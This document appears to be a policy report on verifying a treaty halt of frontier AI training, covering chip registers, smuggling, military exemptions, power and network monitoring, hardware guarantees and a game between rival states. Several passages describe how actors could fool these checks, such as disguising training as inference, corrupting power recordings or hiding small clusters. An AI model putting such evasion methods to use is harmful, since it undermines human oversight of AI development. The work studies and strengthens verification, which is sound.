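The nuclear precedent is weakest for military programs. The IAEA accounts for nearly all nuclear material in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, but the five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, do not submit their weapons material to the same checks. Full chip accounting would require those two countries to accept checks on their military chips that they have not accepted on their weapons plutonium.

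### Finding data centers that nobody declared

Inspectors have to find out where missing chips went. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task from checking known data centers, and would use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence to do it.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Larger sites have recognizable buildings, electrical substations and heat signatures. The estimates below are based on a draw of 700 watts per H100 and Epoch AI's estimate that a whole data center uses about twice as much power as its chips. The last column gives the MIRI draft's timetable for registering clusters of each size.

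| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Chance of finding it | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Hard to hide | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably findable | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Challenging | Year 2 |

This timetable allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, which conflicts with the draft's own 120-day deadline. A state still looking for small clusters after 120 days would be in breach, and one hiding them could claim to be still looking. Separate legal deadlines for each cluster size would solve this.

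More efficient chips will also make hidden clusters harder to find. Nvidia's B200 chip draws about 1,000 watts and does 8-bit calculations more than twice as fast as an H100. A site with enough B200s to match 10,000 H100s would need only about 9 megawatts. If intelligence services look for large power supplies, the smallest computing capacity they can detect will grow with each generation of chips.

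Governments can hide AI chips more easily than companies can. A company's data center normally uses the public electricity grid and needs local permits, while an army can build underground, generate its own power and close the airspace. It can also put the computers on a base that has other reasons to use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest checking aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which also use a lot of electricity, but a government would resist similar visits to radar stations or weapons laboratories.

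Intelligence services have found secret state facilities in the past. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, before it began operating. American officials said they had been watching it for several years. Those enforcing a halt might not have that long, because a government could move finished chips into an existing building in weeks.

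Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips as the main method and searching for data centers as a supplement. They point out that better distributed training could let many small data centers act as one large one. Finding every large site would then not be enough, but a count of chips would still show that some were missing, wherever they had been moved.

Human sources are also less dependable in state programs. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs are easy to set up, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Building a secret data center takes electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers as well as AI researchers. A company's employees can resign and call a regulator, but an army can use vetted staff for all these jobs and threaten them with prison if they talk.

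### Chips made before the count

When a halt began, tens of millions of AI chips would already be in use, and most would be easy to find. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of this capacity has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China. Accurate registers from those two countries would cover about four fifths of the total.

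The remaining chips matter more than their share suggests, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Companies could do this too, but idle chips lose value quickly and shareholders would object, whereas an army can afford to store equipment it may never use.

Old records can help check a government's first declaration. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and accepted full inspections in 1991, the IAEA compared years of operating records from the country's enrichment plant with the uranium it had declared, and found no evidence that anything was missing. Inspectors could similarly compare records of old chip sales with registers. But South Africa wanted to prove that it had disarmed, and a government with something to hide might say its records were classified or lost.

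AI chips typically last only a few years in service, while plutonium remains usable for thousands of years. If inspectors reliably counted all new chips, a hidden stock of old ones would gradually wear out or become outdated, although better training methods could make the old chips more useful in the meantime.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and about 3 percent of the world's. Public allegations alone cover nearly 300,000, including an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Investigators probably miss most smuggling, and Epoch AI assumes in its middle case that they detect only a quarter of it.

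Other estimates are compatible with this but equally uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington research group, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, but thought it could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million H100s.

Most known smuggling cases involve private traders, so smuggling is now mainly a commercial problem. Inspectors would know that smuggled chips existed, because a monitored factory had made them and they were missing from a register, but would not know where they were.

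Selling these chips is legal inside China, so their owners may have little to fear from Chinese police. But the owners might still refuse to register the chips, because serial numbers could expose their suppliers to prosecution in the United States. An American amnesty for smuggling that took place before the halt would bring more chips into the registers, but it would do little to reveal chips that the Chinese army had bought and wanted to keep secret.

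### Chinese domestic production

A chip from an unmonitored factory undermines the accounts more than a smuggled one does. It appears in neither the production total nor the registers, so the two can match even when the chip is in a secret data center.

China is the main concern because it is building its own supply chain. Epoch AI reports that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China. An Ascend 910B is about a third as fast as an H100, so Huawei's output equaled roughly 65,000 H100s. If a tenth of it had disappeared, that would have been enough for a data center of about 6,500 H100s, which is smaller than those intelligence services could probably find.

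A private company would struggle to build a secret chip factory, but a government could order an existing one to run an extra production line and keep inspectors out. China and the United States both have advanced factories on their territory and could do this. Foreign inspectors would need to be permanently stationed at plants in both countries. They could compare each plant's output with its purchases of wafers, memory and replacement parts. China's growing ability to make these supplies itself will weaken that check unless inspectors monitor the suppliers too.

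### Classified purchases

A government can buy chips through a front company and forbid the seller to discuss the sale. During the Cold War, the CIA used front companies to buy Soviet titanium for American spy planes. Companies also use intermediaries, but only a government can classify an invoice or tell customs officers to ignore a shipment.

Public data offer little help in counting government-controlled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts all the chips Epoch believes were sold to Chinese companies into one category, so it does not show how many the Chinese government controls. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, and they propose letting international inspectors check samples of sales records.

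Monitoring chip factories would largely prevent buyers from hiding new chips, because inspectors would record each chip before it reached a buyer. The treaty could let a ministry register its purchases under a code name in a confidential section, as long as inspectors could visit the site and match the serial numbers. The ministry could keep its purpose and supplier secret but would have to reveal how many chips it had and where they were.

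### Chips inside weapons

An army could explain 5,000 missing powerful chips in ways that a company could not. It could say that they were inside submarines, aircraft and mobile command posts, which foreign inspectors could hardly open. It could also report that chips had been lost in combat, leaving nothing to certify as destroyed.

Most chips in weapons are too weak to matter for AI training. Drone makers have used Nvidia's Jetson modules, for example, and it takes more than a dozen of even the powerful AGX Orin version to match one H100. A treaty could ignore chips below a set speed unless someone collected them into a cluster. The risk comes from larger processors that an army says it has installed in a weapon but has sent to a data center.

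Nuclear rules contain a similar gap. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a country without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from normal inspections to fuel a military submarine. Australia and Brazil have both opened talks with the agency about arrangements for doing so. Inspectors must then check that the uranium really is fuel without learning how the submarine works.

The treaty could keep every processor as powerful as an H100 on the register even after an army installed it in a weapon. The treaty could also give each state a small fixed allowance for such processors, and inspectors could check serial numbers when crews removed them for repair. Processors reported lost in combat would still count against the allowance, so an army could not build up a hidden stock by claiming them as losses.

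## Checking what chips do inside secret sites

A register can show that a ministry has 20,000 H100-equivalents on a closed base, but not how the ministry uses them. The ministry may say that it only runs existing models, but other governments need evidence that no training run there exceeds the halt's limit. The ministry wants to hide its data, targets and models, and perhaps how busy the site is, since a surge of activity might warn a rival of an operation.

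The evidence has to be very exact to rule out a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit. At the speed assumed earlier for each chip, the whole site could complete one in 14 hours, and 200 of its chips, or 1 percent, could do it in 58 days. Over a year the site could perform about 6.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so if inspectors accounted for 99 percent of its computing, the remaining 1 percent would still be enough for six such runs. A frontier run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is much easier to rule out, because it would take about 16 percent of the year's computing.

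Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could verify compliance largely on its own. Three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which inspectors would also use to find undeclared sites. The other three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which only four include technical checks on what chips are doing.

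### Measuring power and heat

During training, a chip's power use dips briefly each time the chip updates the model's parameters, which leaves a pattern in its electricity use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

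They then tried to disguise training as inference. The most successful trick mixed small updates to a few added parameters with long stretches of ordinary inference. A detector that had not been trained on this trick caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, but at least 98 percent once they added a rule to detect the dip in power. The four tricks slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Inspectors could instead record the permitted work and flag anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200. The monitor caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on all 20,000 of the ministry's chips would raise more than 50,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

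The owner could also spoil the recording. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording could make the monitor miss a hidden training run completely, without raising any extra alarms. Inspectors could instead make the recording on their own chips, but they would need a copy of the ministry's model, and the signals from the two sets of chips would have to match.

These probes require access to individual servers and may reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used such physical signals to recover model parameters and reconstruct users' text. Chips also report their own power use, but the owner could use software to forge those figures.

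A slower meter on the site's main power supply would reveal less, and inspectors would not need to touch the computers. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter could detect this rhythm in a simulated data center. A meter taking at least two readings a second caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

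The best way to hide a training run was to vary the amount of work in each step, but over a day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the runs that did this. In small-scale tests, this method also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

These results are encouraging for detecting a frontier run but not a smaller one. In the simulation, the main run accounted for 90 percent of the AI computing's peak power. A run on 200 of the ministry's 20,000 chips would produce a far fainter signal. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm, and an army might smooth the signal by putting large batteries between the chips and the meter. Heat measurements can confirm roughly how much power a site uses, but heat builds up too slowly to show a one-second rhythm.

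### Slowing the links between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast chips can communicate. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code, data or models.

Limiting bandwidth works because training moves far more data than inference does. Scher and Thiergart use the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. During training, each group must send about 810 gigabytes of corrections every 6.2 seconds. A group running the finished model needs to receive only about 85 kilobytes of text per second. A limit of one megabit per second would leave enough capacity for inference, but a single exchange of corrections would take 75 days. Even compressed to one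 bit per parameter, the exchange would take almost five days.

Slow links between groups of chips don't stop one group from training a model by itself. At the speed assumed earlier, a group of 128 chips would need about 25 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but only 90 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A group of 16 would need two years for the smaller run, but would also run large models less efficiently. Slow links could therefore rule out a frontier run at the ministry's site, but inspectors would need smaller groups or other evidence to enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

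Scher and Thiergart think this method would need only minor changes to existing equipment. But inspectors would have to enter the building, seal the switches and install tamper-proof cameras to make sure nobody replaced the cables. The ministry could ask them to point the cameras only at the wiring, to avoid filming staff or screens. Each group might also need a metal enclosure to block hidden radio links. If the ministry's government left the treaty, technicians could quickly restore the fast connections.

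### Re-running work and releasing one answer

Inspectors could also ask the ministry to log everything its chips do. For each entry, the ministry would immediately give inspectors a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the data. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the ministry later changed the entry. Inspectors would then choose entries at random, and a computer that both sides trusted would repeat the work. The inspectors would learn only whether the results matched.

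If one log entry in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). Checks here would need to be about that sensitive, since a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would use roughly 1/600 of the ministry's yearly computing. But random checks can't find work that the ministry left out of the log. To find it, inspectors would have to compare the logged work with the site's total capacity, using power measurements to estimate how heavily the chips had been used.

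One technical problem is that a model can give slightly different answers when someone repeats the same work, which makes an honest log look false. Baker and colleagues also list the need for tests that recognize code and data designed to fool the check.

The trusted computer is the hardest part for an army to accept. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data center that the parties would build and guard together. Neither side could see the other's data, and only the results would leave. An intelligence agency would still have to bring secret files to a building it did not fully control. Harack and colleagues are not sure anyone can make such a place secure enough. They estimate that a crash program could cover a few important data centers in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years. They expect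 the methods available soonest to suit civilian sites better than military ones.

The ministry might prefer to keep the checking computer on its own base, with no connection to the outside, and release only a short statement. Scher and Thiergart describe a version for inference in which one country supplies software that screens the inputs and outputs of another country's models. The software could report only "permitted" or "not permitted". One answer a day would total 365 bits a year, equivalent to fewer than 50 letters of ordinary text, so the answers could leak very little.

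But both sides would have to trust the software. The ministry would want to read its code in case it was secretly searching for military plans, while the inspectors would want to hide some of their tests so the ministry could not prepare for them. When the answer was "not permitted", someone would have to look at the material. Scher and Thiergart suggest an isolated committee from several countries, which most intelligence agencies would strongly resist.

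Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would hash everything entering and leaving a data center. It splits the light in the outgoing optical fiber, so the owner can confirm that inspectors receive only hashes. They expect a small team of engineers to develop a demonstration model in a few months. The device would mainly stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the site. That would constrain a company, which has to send its model's answers to customers, more than an army, which could train a model and use it on the same base.

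### Devices that guard each chip

A more ambitious proposal would put a second, secure processor beside each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that governments could use these devices in their own high-security data centers. The devices could later help verify internationally that nobody was exceeding a FLOP limit without approval.

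Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a sensitive site where a biology laboratory handles dangerous data. The laboratory could prove that its chips were analyzing the data and not training a powerful model, without revealing the analysis. Inspectors would also need to be sure that nobody was taking the data elsewhere for training.

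If a device only reports what a chip does, the owner can stop the reports at any moment and start training. Aarne and Petrie therefore also describe devices that block forbidden work. Neither kind of device can detect what happens on chips that lack one.

An army would worry about who made the device and what else it could do. Two blocs that did not trust each other could each supply one of two processors, and the chip would lock unless both gave the same output. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost from 5 percent to 10 percent. An army would probably worry more about a foreign off switch. The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation as a possible method and puts it under the control of the treaty's council, so only the United States and China could be sure of blocking its use.

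Estimates of readiness vary with the type of device. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that features built into chips would need another two to five years to withstand a capable government. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The 2026 power tests partly support this, but they used single chips and simulations. No published test has shown that any of these methods works in a military data center.

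### Lighter access for sensitive sites

The MIRI draft would combine most of these methods. Article VII requires each state to accept continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. The treaty's technical body could use inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip devices, declarations and re-runs.

An agreement to halt training could rely more on automated methods at sites that matter to national security, give foreign inspectors less physical access there and put them under stricter security rules. Scher and colleagues say this would make the agreement easier for armed forces and intelligence agencies to accept, but worry that it could weaken the agreement if members thought it unfair. A company might resent having inspectors in its server rooms while a ministry with the same chips kept them outside. States might also label ordinary data centers as sensitive to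 get easier treatment.

The arrangement also relies on technology that is not ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology, but at sensitive sites Article VII replaces physical access with such technology. Scher wrote in 2026 that checks on chip use still needed significant research.

If the technical body decides that its methods cannot provide enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to power off the chips and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. Article VII makes no exception for military sites, so a ministry that refused effective checks could lose the use of its chips. But the United States or China might use its veto to protect its own ministry.

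### Managed access and perimeter monitoring

Some weapons treaties already have rules meant to allow inspections while protecting military secrets. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, "managed access" allows the host government to remove documents, cover equipment and limit inspectors to some of the buildings, which they choose at random. The government can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a listed chemical. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

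An AI halt could copy some of these rules. Inspectors might pick 20 server racks at random from a hall of 500 and use instruments that show only whether training is taking place. But managed access also lets the host log off its computers, which would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection.

Britain rehearsed such inspections at its own military sites before the convention opened for signature. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though, as Scher notes, the accused state has no right to refuse one. Managed access may have made the convention easier for armed forces to accept, but without a real case, nobody knows how well it would work against a government with something to hide.

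Perimeter monitoring has a better record. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It let each side station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's former missile plants for up to 13 years, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The inspectors could measure and weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

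Votkinsk was difficult because it still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors used a large X-ray machine to tell the two missiles apart without entering the factory. In March 1990 Soviet officials moved missiles out without allowing a scan because of a dispute over how the machine worked. The two governments then agreed on procedures.

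By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors stopped monitoring the factory gates in 2001. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The inspectors had given good evidence about two factories, but they couldn't prevent a government from building a missile years later.

Guards at the gate of a data center could make sure that nobody brought in extra chips or faster cables. They would be unlikely to catch someone carrying out a finished model on a portable drive, and an army might never take the model off the base. Scher and colleagues think that power, heat and network measurements from outside would give some clues, but that inspectors would need methods inside the site for reasonable assurance.

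### Keeping AI chips away from other secrets

Inspections would be less threatening if inspectors could see little besides the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, and Harack and colleagues advise governments to start doing so now. The imaginary ministry could put its chips in a plain building outside the main base and connect it to the analysts by an encrypted line. Foreign inspectors could then visit without passing a radar station or a weapons depot.

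Under the MIRI draft, states should avoid putting AI chips in the same facility as other computers, apart from supporting equipment, because separation would make power readings easier to interpret. Scher and colleagues compare this to the START I treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. They accept that separating computers may sometimes cause more trouble than it saves.

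Weapons work is harder to separate from AI training when the same machine can do both. El Capitan runs nuclear weapons simulations on chips that could also train an AI model. Article VII partly addresses this by allowing limits on the numerical precision of calculations. Many physics simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Inspectors could therefore limit the machine's speed on low-precision numbers without affecting most of its simulations, if engineers could make the limit hard to remove.

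Armies also have reason to resist putting AI chips in a separate center at a known address, because it would be easier to attack. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage, since other states could disable the chips if their owner tried to break out of the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centers built into containers. Inspectors might check and seal a container at a neutral site before the army moved it to a secret location. Any monitoring devices would have to work without revealing that location.

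### What inspectors would need to know under each design

If a halt covered only commercial AI, inspectors would not need to monitor a defence ministry's chips, but they would need to know whether the site was truly military. Power measurements can't show this, because a model for tax advisers and one for military targeting can produce the same readings. Contracts, staff lists and users' identities would be better evidence, but an army might consider these more sensitive than its electricity use.

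If the treaty exempted named sites and banned sales of models trained there, inspectors would instead watch for models leaving them. A device like the one from Cankaya and colleagues could help, although guards would also have to search for portable drives. If a model got out unnoticed, a company could sell it under another name.

Under an all-inclusive halt, inspectors would need to establish whether any training run on the ministry's chips exceeded the limit. They wouldn't have to know who the customer was or what the model was for. Checking would be simplest if the ministry declared the secret site for inference only. Inspectors could then treat any sign of training as a possible breach and keep the chips in small groups with slow links. The ministry could train its radar model at a less sensitive site, where inspectors could see the code and data that the MIRI draft requires for a run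 of that size.

Permitted uses would make the inspectors' job harder. If the treaty allowed the ministry to post-train models for defensive work up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, an alarm for training would no longer indicate a breach. Inspectors would have to find out, for each project, how large the run was, which model it changed and whether the work was defensive. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from inference in their tests, but they did not try to distinguish defensive training from other training.

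The exception would therefore require the ministry to reveal more about its work than a simple ban would. Negotiators could reduce this problem by defining permitted uses in terms of what instruments can measure, such as the size of a run or the number of linked chips. Inspectors could use such measurements to verify fairly well that a site is only running existing models, but to verify that it trains models only for "defensive purposes", they would have to examine the data and code that the ministry most wants to hide.

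## Whether an exemption would undo the halt

A state exemption would undo a halt if exempt programs could train the models that the halt forbids companies to train. Without a limit on chips, they could do so within weeks, and sooner as their researchers improved training methods. Rival governments would know this, so each would have a reason to use its own exemption first.

### How fast an exempt program could train

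Suppose a government may use 100,000 H100-equivalents for any purpose. That is about half a percent of what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, and at most half the capacity of Solstice, the computer planned by the US Energy Department. At the speed assumed earlier for 8-bit numbers, the whole site performs:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second

The site would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in just under three hours, and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about twelve days. Going by Scher and colleagues' estimates, it could repeat the training of two open models, DeepSeek-R1 in about 11 hours and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in about 14.

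These times cover only the final training run. Developers also collect data, run experiments and repeat failed runs, so a new program would probably need many months to produce its first good model. An exemption would let a program do all that preparation lawfully and openly, then stay twelve days from a frontier model indefinitely. Under a halt without exemptions, a state attempting a breakout (a dash to finish a forbidden system before others can respond) would have to prepare in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout times could be short if AI chips remain in existence, whereas dismantling the chips and their supply chain might stretch them to a decade or more.

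The twelve days matter more because many frontier models do not need far more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than that, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

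According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks that a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can miss capable models, and that relying on it left the incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which the exempt site would pass in 28 hours.

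On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another participant concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones could have used more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

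Nesov supposes in a reply that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Even if that guess is right, the exempt site could do that much training in five weeks, or in about ten weeks with 16-bit numbers. The uncertainty matters much more for a site with 1,000 chips, which would need three years for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and nearly ten years for 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

### Research inside exempt laboratories

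If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* / *g*<sup>2</sup> in two years. Researchers disagree widely about *g*:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6, holding the training data and the size of the model fixed.
- *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.
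- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its figure by tracking the cheapest model yet to attain each level of ability.

The table applies some of these rates, and the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, to an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today.

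| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed in two years | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents | Time on 1,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.5 days | 15 months |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 31 hours | 4 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, upper end | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8 hours | 1 month |
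| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 hours | 12 days |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5 minutes | 8 hours |

None of these rates is reliable. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers have few models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one common method, applied carelessly, could yield an estimated 5<sup>12</sup>-fold improvement in a year, which is more than 200 million-fold. Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in data, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of the progress. MIRI's figure describes how little compute later developers need to match a level that someone has already reached, sometimes by learning from a stronger model's answers. An exempt laboratory ahead of everyone else would have no stronger model to learn from.

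AI may also be speeding up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the unpublished evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remain very uncertain about it. An exempt laboratory could use the same kind of help, whatever the size of the speed-up.

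A cap on an exempt program's chips might slow its research, because some innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such innovations. One was the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Epoch AI cautions that the paper extrapolates from these tiny runs to runs at least 100,000 times larger.

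Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects growth in computing to explain little of the progress that AI companies measure, because they probably measure it every few months. If so, an exempt laboratory with a fixed number of chips could still improve quickly.

An exempt laboratory's discoveries would also endanger the rest of the halt if they leaked. At Epoch AI's rate of progress, two years of leaked improvements would let any company match today's 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP models with a 10<sup>24</sup>-FLOP training run, which the MIRI draft permits with approval. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at their rate of threefold a year. An exempt laboratory could make a similar discovery without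 other governments knowing that the halt's compute limit had become too high.

### A game between two rivals

A simple game shows how the law affects a government's choice. Two rival states each decide whether to hold back or train a frontier model for their armed forces. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one trains, it scores 4 for the advantage it gains, and its rival scores −8. If both train, each scores −5, because neither gets ahead and both face the dangers. The numbers are invented, and the table gives one state's score.

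| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −8 |
| Train under an exemption | 4 | −5 |
| Train in breach of an all-inclusive halt | −2 | −11 |

Under an exemption, each state does better by training, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −5 instead of −8 if the rival trains. Both states therefore train and score −5, although both would have preferred to hold back together.

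The last row adds an expected penalty. Suppose other states have a 60 percent chance of detecting a forbidden run and would respond with sanctions or sabotage that lower the offender's payoff by 10. The expected penalty is then 6, which makes holding back the better choice in both columns. If the penalty stayed at 10, any chance of detection above 40 percent would be enough. Under an exemption, a satellite might reveal the same training run with certainty, but other states would have no breach to punish.

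An all-inclusive halt also fails in this game if the penalty is too small. If the offender expected only diplomatic protests, with a penalty of 3, the expected penalty would be 1.8, and it would still be better off training alone. There is a real risk that the penalty would be too small for the United States or China, because the MIRI draft's council acts by consensus and could not formally punish either. Other states would have to act on their own. Barnett accepts that leaders might lack the will to do so, but expects that those worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules.

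Detection could still deter a state from running an exempt program if its rival would respond by starting one too. A state that gained 4 in one round and lost 5 in the next would have done better to hold back. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival notices quickly and the first model does not give its owner a lasting lead, and both conditions are doubtful when a training run takes twelve days on a closed base.

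The choice changes if governments seriously fear losing control of their own AI. Suppose that being the only state to train scores −2 even when training is lawful, because the danger outweighs the advantage. Each state would then hold back if it were sure the other would too. If *p* is the chance that the rival is training, holding back scores −8*p* on average and training scores −2 − 3*p*, so training is the better choice once *p* exceeds 40 percent.

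Two governments that both wanted to stop training could still continue because neither could see what the other was doing. Scher and colleagues describe a similar dilemma, in which leaders weigh the risk that a covert project will succeed despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. With an exemption, leaders would have to worry about lawful secret projects as well as covert violations.

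### Fuel for nuclear submarines

States have exempted military or supposedly peaceful work from other treaties, with mixed results. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities", in the words of the IAEA's standard agreement (INFCIRC/153, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists). The treaty forbids them nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the agreement therefore allows what PNNL's *Legal Foundations of Safeguards* calls the "non-application of safeguards" to material for non-peaceful activities.

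The paragraph's conditions require a state to promise not to use the material in explosives, agree with the IAEA on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets.

For about fifty years no state used the exemption. Canada planned to buy nuclear submarines in 1987 but dropped the idea two years later. Several states have since shown interest. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to develop naval reactors. Brazil opened talks in 2022 under an equivalent clause in its own agreement, and Australia followed in 2023 as part of AUKUS, its defense partnership with Britain and the United States. In September 2026 South Korea formally notified the IAEA that it wanted talks too, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says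 Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

The exemption is still in place. China has objected to the AUKUS deal at the IAEA since 2021, and FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) shows that the agency's board was still debating the deal five years later. The submarines Australia plans to buy carry enough highly enriched uranium for many bombs, although Australia has promised not to open their sealed reactors.

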